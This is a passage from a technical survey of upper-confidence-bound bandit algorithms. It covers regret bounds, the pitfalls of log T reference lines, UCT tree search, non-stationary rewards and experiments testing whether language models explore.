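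Izri and colleagues prove that when $c\ge4$ in UCB-V's bonus, each arm's contribution to the regret is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of its UCB1 and UCB-V bounds. For the usual $c=1.2$, which the experiments use, they prove only that the regret is at most a constant times the sum of the two bounds. That sum is never smaller than UCB1's bound, so they prove no improvement over UCB1 at this setting.

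One experiment had 20 arms with normal rewards, half with low variance and half with high variance. After 40,000 rounds, the average regret over 50 runs was 1,373 for UCB1, 3,729 for UCB-V and 1,267 for UCB-min. Replacing UCB-V inside UCB-min with UCB-V2, a 2025 refinement by Fan and colleagues, lowered the regret to 799, compared with 851 for UCB-V2 alone. The theorem does not cover this version of UCB-min. None of the policies' guarantees applied in this experiment, because they assumed a reward range of 1 and the standard deviations went up to 4. On film ratings between 0 and 5, every method had nearly linear regret over 3,000 rounds when given the correct range, and did much better with a range of 1. These results favour UCB-min in practice but do not test its guarantee.

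### The policies compared

The table gives the proved coefficient of $\ln T$ in each inferior arm's contribution to the regret, with the value for the running example in brackets where there is one. The worst-case column gives upper bounds. Those with a logarithm come from treating small and large gaps separately, as for UCB1. All the policies except Lai's index need rewards in a known range, here 0 to 1.

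| Policy | Index | Coefficient of $\ln T$ | Worst-case order | Also needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | $\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{2\ln t/n_a}$ | $2/\Delta_a$ (20) | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | nothing |
| UCB with a narrower bonus | $\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{(\ln t+3\ln\ln t)/(2n_a)}$ | $1/(2\Delta_a)$ (5) | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | nothing |
| UCB-V | $\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{2cs_a^2\ln t/n_a}+3c\ln t/n_a$ | $10(\sigma_a^2/\Delta_a+2)$ (36) | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | nothing |
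| KL-UCB | largest $q$ with $n_a\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q)\le\ln t+3\ln\ln t$ | $\Delta_a/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ (2.25) | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | nothing |
| MOSS | $\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\ln_+(T/(Kn_a))/(2n_a)}$ | order $K/\Delta_{\min}$ for all arms together | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $T$ |
| KL-UCB++ | KL-UCB with a limit that reaches zero at $T/K$ plays | $\Delta_a/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ (2.25) | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $T$; reward family for the optimal constant |
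| KL-UCB-switch | empirical KL-UCB, then MOSS | $\Delta_a/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*)$ (2.25) | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $T$, except in the later version |
| Lai's index, normal rewards | $\hat\mu_a+\sigma\sqrt{2\max\{1,\ln(T'/n_a)\}/n_a}$ | $2\sigma^2/\Delta_a$ | $\sigma\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | $T$ and $\sigma$ |
| UCB-min | $\hat\mu_a$ plus the smaller of the UCB1 and UCB-V bonuses | order $\min\{\sigma_a^2/\Delta_a+1,\,1/\Delta_a\}$ for $c\ge4$ | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | nothing |

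## 2016 to 2026: what a log T reference line does and does not show

Papers on bandits often plot a policy's regret next to a line labelled $\log T$. A close match between the two is usually weak evidence that the policy has logarithmic regret, because regret becomes logarithmic only after an initial period that can last longer than the simulation, and because other growth rates can look almost the same over the horizons shown.

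### Reading the line

These plots often have a logarithmic time axis, on which 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds are equally spaced. A regret of $c\ln T+b$ is then a straight line that rises by about $2.3c$ with each tenfold increase in $T$. Regret that grows like a power of $T$ bends upward. On an ordinary time axis, both $\ln T$ and $\sqrt T$ become less steep as $T$ grows, which makes them harder to tell apart by eye.

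The slope $c$ depends on the gaps, and its meaning depends on which result the line represents. The table uses the running example, with success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8.

| What the line represents | Formula | What a curve below it means |
|---|---|---|
| The 2002 upper bound for UCB1 | $80\ln T+0.43$ | UCB1 behaves as the theorem guarantees |
| The Lai–Robbins constant | $2.25\ln T$ | The horizon is short, or the policy is not consistent |
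| A growth rate only | $c\ln T$, for a $c$ chosen to suit the plot | Nothing |

The first two lines have very different slopes, so a caption has to state which one the plot shows. If the line represents only a growth rate, its height and slope are arbitrary, and the only useful check is whether the regret curve is also straight. Even a straight curve is evidence only about the horizons in the plot.

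### Linear, transitional and logarithmic regret

In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier and colleagues divide the growth of regret into three phases. At first, the policy has too little information to favour any arm, so it plays them all about equally often and regret grows almost linearly. In a transition phase, the differences between the arms start to show. In the final phase, the policy has identified the best arm with high confidence, and its occasional plays of other arms only confirm this. Regret grows logarithmically only in this last phase, which applications may never reach, especially those with many arms.

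Their lower bounds for the linear phase hold for every bandit problem and almost every sensible policy. One of them assumes only that the policy plays a best arm at least as often, in expectation, as uniform random choice would. An arm $a$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\ge\frac{T}{K}\left(1-\sqrt{2T\,\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*,\mathcal{D})}\right).$$

Up to round $1/(8\mathcal{K}_{\inf})$, the policy must play arm $a$ on average at least half as often as it would if it played all arms equally. The proof uses the same inequality as the short proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. In an altered problem where arm $a$ is best, the policy must play it at least $T/K$ times on average. When $T$ is small, the rewards in the altered and true problems are hard to tell apart, so the policy must play arm $a$ nearly as often in the true problem.

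For two coins with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, the limit is 625 rounds, during which the weaker coin receives at least a quarter of the plays. Garivier and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations on this pair using Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each and plays the arm with the highest draw. The weaker coin received between a quarter and a half of the plays, as predicted, and the linear phase appeared to last longer than the theorem guarantees. In the running example, where the gap is much easier to detect, the limit is less than three rounds.

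More arms make the linear phase longer. For seven coins with success probabilities from 0.043 to 0.05, the bound for a single arm covers only the first 231 rounds. A second bound, which requires mild extra conditions on the policy, counts the plays of all inferior arms together. It covers 1,619 rounds, during which the inferior arms receive at least 43% of the plays.

### Regret below the "lower bound"

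Garivier and colleagues also simulated Thompson sampling on six coins with success probabilities 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. Its regret, averaged over 500 runs, stayed well below the Lai–Robbins line at every horizon they plotted.

The reference line for this problem is about $16.3\ln T$. At 1,000 rounds it is 112, while the worst possible policy, playing the worst coin every time, has a regret of only 45. The line stays above that policy's regret until about round 2,900, and above the regret of uniform random choice until about round 5,200, so regret below the line this early doesn't show that a policy is good.

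None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the limit of $R_T/\ln T$. A limit allows any correction that grows more slowly than $\ln T$, and such a correction can itself grow without bound. Garivier and colleagues proved a lower bound on the plays of each inferior arm of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\ge\frac{\ln T}{\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^*,\mathcal{D})}-O(\ln\ln T).$$

The result applies to policies that play each inferior arm $a$ at most order $\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times on every problem in the class, and requires a mild regularity condition on the class. The paper also cites an upper bound by Honda and Takemura with a negative correction of order $\ln\ln T$, so a correction of this size does occur.

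A policy's regret can therefore fall ever further below the line while their ratio tends to 1. For example, $\ln T-\ln\ln T$ is 19% below $\ln T$ at $10^6$ rounds and 12% below at $10^{12}$.

The finite-time lower bound is too weak to replace the line at ordinary horizons. Its explicit version subtracts a term containing $9\ln\ln T$, so even with favourable constants the bound is positive only after more than $10^{13}$ rounds.

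The Lai–Robbins bound applies only to consistent policies, so an inconsistent policy can also stay below the line. Chen and Lu (2023), in *Little Exploration is All You Need*, replaced the usual bonus with $(\alpha\ln t/n_a)^\tau$. For $\tau>1/2$ this shrinks faster than UCB1's bonus as an arm is played. In simulations with normal rewards, repeated 4,096 times, the new policy's regret fell below the Lai–Robbins line when the noise was high and the horizon fairly short. But $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown gaps. If it is 10% too small, Chen and Lu's regret bound grows like $T^{0.1}$ times a logarithm. A regret plot on one problem does not show whether $\alpha$ would be large enough on others.

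### A formula for UCB1's actual regret

An estimate of the regret makes a better reference curve than a limiting constant. Han, Khamaru and Zhang's *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* derives such an estimate for normal rewards with known standard deviation $\sigma$. Their version of UCB1 has a bonus of $\sigma\gamma/\sqrt{n_a}$ with $\gamma=\sqrt{2\ln T}$, so it uses the horizon $T$ instead of the current round, which the 2002 policy uses.

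The formula comes from imagining that the averages equal the true means and that the policy can divide its plays continuously. UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest index, which lowers that index, so the indices stay equal. Let $n_*$ be the number of plays of a best arm and $n_a$ that of arm $a$. Then

$$\mu_a+\frac{\sigma\gamma}{\sqrt{n_a}}=\mu^*+\frac{\sigma\gamma}{\sqrt{n_*}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_a=\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_*}}+\frac{\Delta_a}{\sigma\gamma}\right)^{-2}.$$

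The plays of all the arms must add up to $T$, which determines $n_*$. A computer can find $n_*$ by bisection, and the predicted regret is then $\sum_a\Delta_a n_a$.

With two arms, $\sigma=1$ and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives the following.

| Rounds $T$ | Predicted regret of UCB1 | Lai–Robbins formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 138 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 184 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 173 | 230 | 0.75 |
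| 1,000,000 | 249 | 276 | 0.90 |
| 100,000,000 | 364 | 368 | 0.99 |

The difference comes from the best arm's own bonus. At 10,000 rounds, the best arm has about 9,120 plays and a bonus of 0.045, so the inferior arm's index falls below the best arm's once the inferior arm's bonus has fallen to 0.145. The Lai–Robbins formula corresponds to waiting until that bonus equals the gap of 0.1. Since the number of plays varies with the inverse square of the bonus, stopping at 0.145 instead halves the regret. By a million rounds, the best arm's bonus is only 0.005 and makes little difference.

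The predicted regret is below the line but rises more steeply. Between 10,000 and a million rounds it increases by 162, compared with 92 for the Lai–Robbins formula. This version of UCB1 attains the optimal constant of 20, but a straight line fitted to these two points has a slope of 35 per unit of $\ln T$ because the transition phase is still ending. The steeper slope is therefore not evidence that UCB1 misses the constant.

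Han and colleagues prove that the Lai–Robbins formula is accurate for this policy when every positive gap is much larger than

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\ln T}{T}},$$

provided that $T$ is large compared with $K$ and no gap is so large that the arm gets only a few plays. The threshold is 0.043 at 10,000 rounds in the example and 0.005 at a million. The gap of 0.1 is therefore about twice the threshold at the shorter horizon and 19 times the threshold at the longer one. For a gap of 0.01 at 10,000 rounds, the new formula predicts a regret of 42. The Lai–Robbins formula gives 1,842, although no policy can lose more than 100.

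The theorem guarantees little at these horizons because its bound on the relative error is an unspecified constant times a quantity that is still above 0.5 at a million rounds. A simulation by Han and colleagues with two arms, $\sigma=0.1$ and 3,000 rounds provides better evidence. Over 1,000 runs for gaps between 0.01 and 0.25, the measured regret closely followed their formula, while the Lai–Robbins formula matched only at the larger gaps.

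### Confidence intervals after UCB1

Han and colleagues also prove a result about each arm's actual number of plays, not just the average. As $T$ grows, the ratio of the actual number to the predicted number tends to 1, a property called stability. This matters when estimating an arm's mean from data that UCB1 collected. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, the average plus or minus $1.96\sigma/\sqrt{n_a}$, assumes that the number of plays does not depend on the rewards. The greedy policy violates this assumption badly, because it stops playing arms whose early rewards were low. Under UCB1 the number of plays still depends on the rewards, but for large $T$ it varies so little that the average behaves almost as if the sample size were fixed in advance. A 1982 theorem of Lai and Wei then implies that the error, in units of $\sigma/\sqrt{n_a}$, is approximately normal. So the interval is valid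 in the limit, and its coverage was accurate in simulations with two arms and 10,000 rounds. Convergence can be slow, however, and at finite horizons some bias remains because an arm's average and its number of plays are correlated. *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (2025) quantifies this bias.

Low regret does not guarantee stability. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) finds that optimistic policies with the best possible worst-case regret are unstable. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) obtains stability by increasing the variance of the distributions Thompson sampling draws from, and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) does so by making the draws more optimistic. Ordinary confidence intervals are therefore safe only for policies that have been proved stable.

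### Small powers of T look like logarithms

Regret that grows like $T^{0.1}$ is not logarithmic, and it eventually exceeds any logarithmic regret. But $T^{0.1}$ stays below $\ln T$ until about $3.4\times10^{15}$ rounds. At a million rounds, $T^{0.1}$ is 4.0 and $\ln T$ is 13.8.

The shape of a regret curve is little help in distinguishing logarithmic growth from a small power of $T$. At 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, $T^{0.1}$ equals 2.00, 2.51, 3.16 and 3.98. The best straight line on a logarithmic time axis misses each of these values by less than 4%, so ordinary variation between runs can hide the upward bend. Extended to $10^{12}$ rounds, the line reaches 7.9, half the true value of 15.8.

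A simulation can still give evidence of how regret grows if it covers several horizons and compares the increase in regret over successive tenfold steps in $T$. If regret is logarithmic, these increases eventually level off, while if it grows as $T^{0.1}$, each is 26% larger than the last. Policies such as MOSS use $T$ in their index and need a separate set of runs for each horizon, because a policy tuned for a long run has different regret at the halfway point than one tuned for half as many rounds.

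Experiments should also vary the gaps. In the logarithmic phase, halving a small gap roughly doubles the slope. Gaps near $\sigma\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$ also test the policy where the logarithmic formula is least informative and regret is close to its worst case.

A few very bad runs can make up much of the expected regret. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 a policy settles on arm 2 of the running example for 100,000 rounds. That run has a regret of 10,000, which adds 10 to the expected regret, compared with a Lai–Robbins figure of 26. About 90% of experiments with 100 runs would contain no such run. High quantiles of regret and the share of runs that stop playing the best arm are therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

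A fitted growth rate is informative only if the data rule out alternatives. Fitting both $c\ln T+b$ and $cT^p+b$, with an interval for $p$, shows how well the data distinguish logarithmic from polynomial growth. If the interval includes both 0.1 and values close to zero, the experiment cannot determine whether regret is logarithmic.

### UCB1 as a yardstick for language models

These problems became practical when researchers began testing whether language models can explore. In these tests, a prompt describes the arms and the rewards so far, and the model picks the next arm. Each round takes at least one call to the model, so the tests use short horizons and few runs.

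In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with UCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy policy. Their main problem had five arms, one with success probability 0.6 and four with 0.4. Most experiments lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs for each combination of model and prompt and 1,000 runs for each standard policy. For 100 rounds of this problem, the Lai–Robbins formula gives 227 plays of the inferior arms, which is more than twice the number of rounds, so these experiments ended long before the logarithmic phase.

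Rewards were misleading at this horizon. The table shows results for GPT-4, with reward rescaled so that always playing the best arm averages 1 and always playing an inferior arm averages 0. A suffix failure is a run in which the policy never plays the best arm after the halfway point.

| Policy or prompt | Median reward | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% |
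| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with random sampling of answers | 0.70 | 40% |
| GPT-4, hint to explore, summarised history and step-by-step reasoning | 0.47 | 0% |

GPT-4 earned a higher median reward than UCB with the basic prompt, although it abandoned the best arm in half of the runs. In the other runs it found that arm quickly and stayed with it, which produces a high reward over 100 rounds. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a few times in more than 60% of the 20 runs, and its average reward was well below UCB's.

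They also looked for the opposite failure, in which a model plays all arms about equally often and never uses what it has learned. Two GPT-4 prompts that asked for a probability distribution over the arms had no suffix failures but failed in this way. Only the prompt in the table's last row avoided both problems. A longer test of that prompt, with 40 runs of 200 rounds, found suffix failures in 3% of runs and a median reward of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for UCB. This supports the conclusion that GPT-4 could explore with enough help, but not that it explored as efficiently as UCB.

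*DORA Explorer* (2026) also uses both regret and suffix failures to evaluate a method for making language models explore more. It treats UCB and Thompson sampling as upper reference levels because both have theoretical guarantees.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, used a broader set of problems and also fitted growth rates. Their 16 bandit tasks varied in the number of arms (5 or 20), the rewards (normally distributed or 0 and 1), the difficulty (two levels), and the arm names (meaningless or descriptive). They ran each method 30 times on each task, for at most 1,000 rounds. A method's win rate was the share of comparisons with other methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

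UCB had a win rate of 90.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 45.5% with the raw history and 60.0% with a summary of each arm's record. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 27.7% with the raw history to 65.6% after Nie and colleagues trained it to imitate UCB's choices. Both models are now old, but the training raised the smaller model's win rate more than the summary raised the larger model's.

To study growth, Nie and colleagues fitted each regret curve with

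$$f(T)=\frac{\lambda(\ln T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta_{\min}}+\beta T+\lambda_2,$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and second-best arms. Logarithmic regret corresponds to $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, while a positive $\beta$ means that regret keeps growing linearly. The small Gemma models had linear regret with almost every method. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to sublinear regret when the prompt included a summary or UCB's bonuses, and the trained version of Flash had sublinear regret with a lower $\alpha$.

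The linear fits are convincing evidence of failure over the rounds tested, but the sublinear fits are weaker evidence of success. With $\alpha$ free to vary, the formula can closely fit growth that is far from logarithmic. For example, a multiple of $(\ln T)^{2.84}$ that equals $\sqrt T$ at 100 and 1,000 rounds stays within about 6% of it in between, and the extra constant $\lambda_2$ allows a closer match. A horizon of 1,000 rounds is also short for UCB itself. On the harder tasks with 20 arms and rewards of 0 and 1, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 1,600 plays of inferior arms by then, more than the number of rounds. Across the tasks with such rewards, UCB played the best arm in 65% of the 1,000 rounds, compared with 11% for Flash with a summary.

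Training can lower average regret without producing reliable exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit tasks by imitation of expert runs and by reinforcement learning. The resulting policies often raised average rewards by exploiting early successes, which made them less robust in the long term. The paper uses suffix failures to detect this problem because such policies can still have low average regret over a short horizon.

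Sublinear regret in other settings is not evidence of exploration either. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reports it in many tasks where losses could change over time, but in the basic version of those tasks the model was told the loss of every option after each round, so it did not need to explore.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) isolates the effect of the arms' names, which UCB1 does not use. Three models played three-armed bandits with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The arms' names were random strings, labels that matched the rewards, or those labels with the best and worst swapped. The paper measures regret as a share of the largest possible regret, with 10 runs per model and condition and 10,000 runs of UCB1.

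In the version without noise, UCB1 scored 0.15. With random arm names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 0.15, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16, and OLMo-3.1 32B scored between 0.29 and 0.47. Helpful names brought some scores down to 0.00, because a model could pick the best arm before seeing any rewards. In a clothing recommendation task where the arm called "Highest" gave the lowest reward, Qwen3-32B scored 0.90 and OLMo scored 1.00, which means OLMo chose the worst arm throughout. Gemini scored 0.22 in that test but 0.56 when the misleading names drew on knowledge about clothes.

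These differences are large enough to show that names can override rewards. But matching UCB1's 0.15 is little evidence of logarithmic regret, because without noise, playing each arm once is enough to identify the best one, and the greedy policy would find it too.

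## 2006 to 2025: rewards that change over time

The 2002 proof assumes that each arm's average estimates one fixed mean. If the mean changes, the average estimates a mixture of the old and new means, weighted by the number of plays in each period. Suppose arm 1 of the running example has an average of 0.9 after 9,000 plays, and its success probability then falls to 0.7. Arm 2, at 0.8, is now better, but arm 1's average takes another 9,000 plays to fall to 0.8. At round 10,000, arm 1's exploration bonus is only 0.045, less than a quarter of the 0.2 error in its average.

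An inferior arm that improves causes a different problem, because the policy may not play it again for a long time. A policy that has played an arm $c\ln t$ times by round $t$ plays it about once every $t/c$ rounds. For UCB1 and a gap of 0.1, $c$ is about 200, so around round one million UCB1 plays the arm about once every 5,000 rounds. A policy that attains the Lai–Robbins constant on the 0.9/0.8 pair has $c=22.5$ and at that point plays arm 2 about once every 44,000 rounds. Policies with smaller constants therefore take longer to detect that an arm has improved.

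When means change, researchers usually measure regret against the best arm in each round, which may be a different arm at different times.

### UCB1 inside a search tree

In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees), which runs UCB1 at every node of a tree of possible moves, treating the moves available there as arms. Each round follows one path from the root to a leaf and collects the reward there. A move's index is the average reward of all earlier paths through it plus $\sqrt{2\ln p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of visits to the node and $n$ is the number of times the search chose that move.

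In tree search, the rewards of a move change over time even though the game stays the same. A move is worth as much as the best leaf below it, but early paths through it often end at worse leaves. Its rewards improve as the search gets better at choosing later moves. Coquelin and Munos point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) that the UCB index is therefore not a true upper confidence bound on the move's value.

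They constructed a tree of depth $D$ in which this matters a great deal. At step $d$ the player can stop and receive $1-d/D$ or continue, and a player who continues all $D$ times receives 1. With $D=10$, stopping gives 0.9 at the first step, 0.8 at the second, and 0 at the tenth. Continuing looks like a mistake at every step until the search finds the final reward.

Let $m_d$ be the number of paths that have continued at least $d$ times before the search first collects 1. None of them has earned more than $1-(d+1)/D$, whereas stopping at step $d$ pays $1-d/D$. For the search to continue at step $d$, the bonus must make up the difference of at least $1/D$:

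$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m_{d-1}}{m_d}}\ge\frac1D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{d-1}\ge\exp\left(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\right).$$

This compounds at every step back to the root, so Coquelin and Munos concluded that the number of rounds UCT needs to find the best leaf can be as large as $D-1$ nested exponentials.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in this argument. When $m_d$ is small, the inequality barely constrains $m_{d-1}$. With $D=10$ and $m_d=2$, for example, it only requires $m_{d-1}$ to be at least 1.01. They showed that the counts at least double with each step towards the root, and applied the exponential inequality only once the counts were large enough. A full binary tree of depth 16 has only 65,536 leaves, but the corrected argument gives a waiting time that takes more than 7,500 digits to write out.

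UCT's regret still grows logarithmically in the limit, because the bonus of a neglected move keeps rising and the search eventually tries every move. But this result doesn't usefully bound the regret of a search that has to stop after a million paths.

Coquelin and Munos also proposed two safer policies. One uses much larger bonuses near the root to allow for slow learning deeper in the tree. For a tree of depth $D$, its regret after $n$ paths is at most of order $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The other runs UCB directly on the leaves, whose means are fixed, and gives each node the highest bound among its children. Both lose some of UCT's appeal because their regret bounds grow exponentially with depth.

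Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain why the 2006 proof of UCT's convergence is incomplete. The proof assumed that the total reward from the bandit at a lower node has exponentially small tails, as a sum of independent rewards does. A UCB policy's regret generally lacks this property even when the means are fixed, so a logarithmic bonus at the parent node may be too small.

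Shah and colleagues fix this with a bonus proportional to $t^{1/4}/\sqrt s$, where $t$ is the number of visits to the node and $s$ the number of times the search chose the move. Suppose that at one level the total reward of $n$ plays differs from its target by more than $z\sqrt n$ with probability at most $\beta/z^\xi$. They prove a bound of the same form one level up, with $\xi/4-1$ in place of $\xi$. Independent bounded rewards at the leaves satisfy such a bound for any $\xi$, so the proof can start with an exponent large enough for the argument to reach the root. After $n$ paths, the error in the root's estimated value is of order $1/\sqrt n$, plus a fraction of any error in the leaf values.

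This guarantee holds for a fixed depth, and a polynomial bonus can still be very slow in a deep tree. Coquelin and Munos had already tried the bonus $t^{1/4}/\sqrt s$ on their example, where the recursion becomes $m_{d-1}\ge(m_d/D^2)^2$. Orseau and Munos give a waiting time of at least $2^{1024}$ paths at depth 25, but their formula yields only $2^{16}$; using natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones reproduces the printed figure. Computing the recursion step by step gives about $2.8\times10^{12}$ paths at depth 25, some 85,000 times the number of leaves, and more than $10^{111}$ at depth 30.

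The Go program AlphaGo Zero and its successors use a bonus of order $\sqrt t/s$, which Shah and colleagues call qualitatively similar to their own. Orseau and Munos prove doubly exponential waiting times for this bonus too, assuming that the program's neural network rates the two moves equally at every step.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that results like these do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a practical number of paths. In the bad tree, every reward seen before the last step points away from the best leaf. The averages are a much better guide in a game where strong moves tend to lead to positions that also score well in early play. The lower bounds rule out a general guarantee for UCT at practical horizons, but they are poor predictors of its performance in a particular game.

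### Logarithmic exploration misses changes

In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) showed that other policies share this difficulty with UCB1. If a policy has logarithmic regret on a stationary problem, its regret is at least of order $T/\ln T$ on some problem that is identical except that the reward distributions change twice.

Their argument starts with an inferior arm that receives about $\ln T$ plays, up to a constant. They divide the run into blocks of order $T/\ln T$ rounds, short enough that the arm gets very few plays in an average block. They then raise the arm's mean above the best arm's during one block and restore it afterwards. The policy can detect this only by playing that arm during the block. As in the Lai–Robbins proof, the evidence is the expected number of those plays times a KL divergence, which is too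 small to distinguish the changed problem from the original. The policy therefore keeps playing other arms for much of the block and loses a fixed amount each time. If the block is the last one, a single change is enough because the mean doesn't have to be restored.

For policies that explore a moderate amount, the product of regret on the stationary problem and regret on the changed problem is at least of order $T$. If one is below order $\sqrt T$, the other must therefore be above it. The usual worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ relies on gaps between the arms' mean rewards that shrink as $T$ grows, but here the gaps can stay fixed.

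### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

A policy can respond faster to changes if it forgets old rewards. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed and Garivier and Moulines analysed, gives a reward from $j$ rounds ago the weight $\gamma^j$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. It applies the same weights when counting plays, so the bonus of a neglected arm grows much faster than under UCB1. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, its index is

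$$\hat\mu_a(\tau)+\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln\min(t,\tau)}{n_a(\tau)}},$$

where the average and the count cover only the window and $\xi$ is a constant above 1/2.

The window length trades two costs against each other. With fixed gaps, the policy needs on the order of $\ln\tau$ plays of each inferior arm per window, and there are about $T/\tau$ windows. After each change, outdated rewards can mislead it for up to $\tau$ rounds. With $\Upsilon$ changes, the number of inferior plays is therefore of order

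$$\frac{T\ln\tau}{\tau}+\Upsilon\tau.$$

A window of order $\sqrt{T\ln T/\Upsilon}$ balances the terms and gives regret of order $\sqrt{\Upsilon T\ln T}$. For discounted UCB, Garivier and Moulines prove a slightly larger rate of $\sqrt{\Upsilon T}\,\ln T$. Both rates are close to the $\sqrt T$ lower bound when the number of changes $\Upsilon$ is fixed, but the user must know $T$ and $\Upsilon$ to choose the window or discount. For 10,000 rounds and two changes, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 430 rounds. If changes arrive at a constant rate, both bounds grow linearly in $T$.

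In one of their simulations, UCB1 adapted faster when an arm improved than when it got worse. Three arms had success probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third rose to 0.9 from round 3,000 to round 5,000 before returning to 0.4. UCB1, run with a smaller bonus than in 2002, responded to the rise quickly because the third arm had few plays and therefore a large bonus. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first arm because the third arm now had a long record of high rewards. Discounted and sliding-window UCB both switched back much sooner.

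### One change can cost a constant fraction of T

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, found a stronger failure. Whenever $T>32K\ln T$, there is a problem with one change on which UCB1's regret exceeds

$$0.3\left(1-\frac1K\right)T.$$

The average loss per round therefore does not tend to zero in the worst case, even with a single change.

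An example of their construction has two arms and 100,000 rounds. For the first 5,000 rounds, both arms give a reward of 0. Their average rewards stay equal, so UCB1 always picks the arm it has played less, and it plays each arm 2,500 times. After that, arm 1 always gives 1 and arm 2 always gives 0.1. The indices are tied when the rewards change, so a random tie-break picks arm 2 with probability 1/2.

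If it does, UCB1 never plays arm 1 again. Arm 1 still has an average of 0 from 2,500 plays, so its index cannot rise above 0.096 before the end. Arm 2's first reward of 0.1 raises its average by more than the extra play reduces its bonus, which puts it ahead. Its average keeps rising towards 0.1, and Mendelson and Tadmor prove that this always outweighs the shrinking bonus. UCB1 then loses 0.9 in each of the remaining 95,000 rounds, or 85,500 in total. Since this happens in half of all runs, the expected regret is about 42,750.

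"Belief inertia" means that old rewards hold the policy to its earlier ranking of the arms. In this example, UCB1 loses reward because it continues to count the 2,500 zeros, which are good evidence about arm 1's old mean, as evidence about the new one. The loss does not come from a lack of early exploration, since UCB1 plays both arms equally often before the change. Constant random exploration does not fix the problem. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that ε-greedy has a worst-case regret of at least $T/8$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$.

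Forgetting helps, but a fixed window has a cost of its own. For every window length from $K$ to $T$, they prove that the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB with at most one change is at least

$$\frac1{20}\min\left\{T,\,(K\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}\right\}.$$

With a short window length $\tau$, the policy keeps discarding the evidence it needs to tell apart two arms with similar mean rewards, even if nothing changes. This adds about $T/\sqrt\tau$ to the regret, ignoring logarithms. With a long window, old rewards can keep the policy on the wrong arm for about $\tau$ rounds after a change. The two losses are equal when $\tau$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

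This does not contradict the $\sqrt{\Upsilon T\ln T}$ rate, because Garivier and Moulines hold the gaps fixed and their constant grows as the gaps shrink, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor choose the gap to suit the window and horizon. On every problem with one change, EXP3.S, a randomised policy designed for rewards that an adversary may choose, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$, which grows more slowly with $T$ than $T^{2/3}$. In Garivier and Moulines's simulations, however, it adapted more slowly than either forgetting policy and did not achieve better results, despite its better worst-case rate.

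### When all arms have good and bad days

In many experiments, the best arm stays the same while the rewards of all arms rise and fall together. For example, people may be more likely to click on any headline on a Tuesday than on a Monday. A policy that changes how often it plays each arm during the week then compares arm averages drawn from different mixes of days.

Suppose headline B's click rate is five percentage points higher than headline A's on both Monday and Tuesday. A policy shows each headline to half of Monday's 1,000 visitors, then shows A to 900 of Tuesday's 1,000 visitors and B to the other 100. The table gives the expected results.

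| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: click rate, visitors | 20%, 500 | 25%, 500 |
| Tuesday: click rate, visitors | 40%, 900 | 45%, 100 |
| Total clicks and visitors | 460 of 1,400 | 170 of 600 |
| Raw average | 32.9% | 28.3% |

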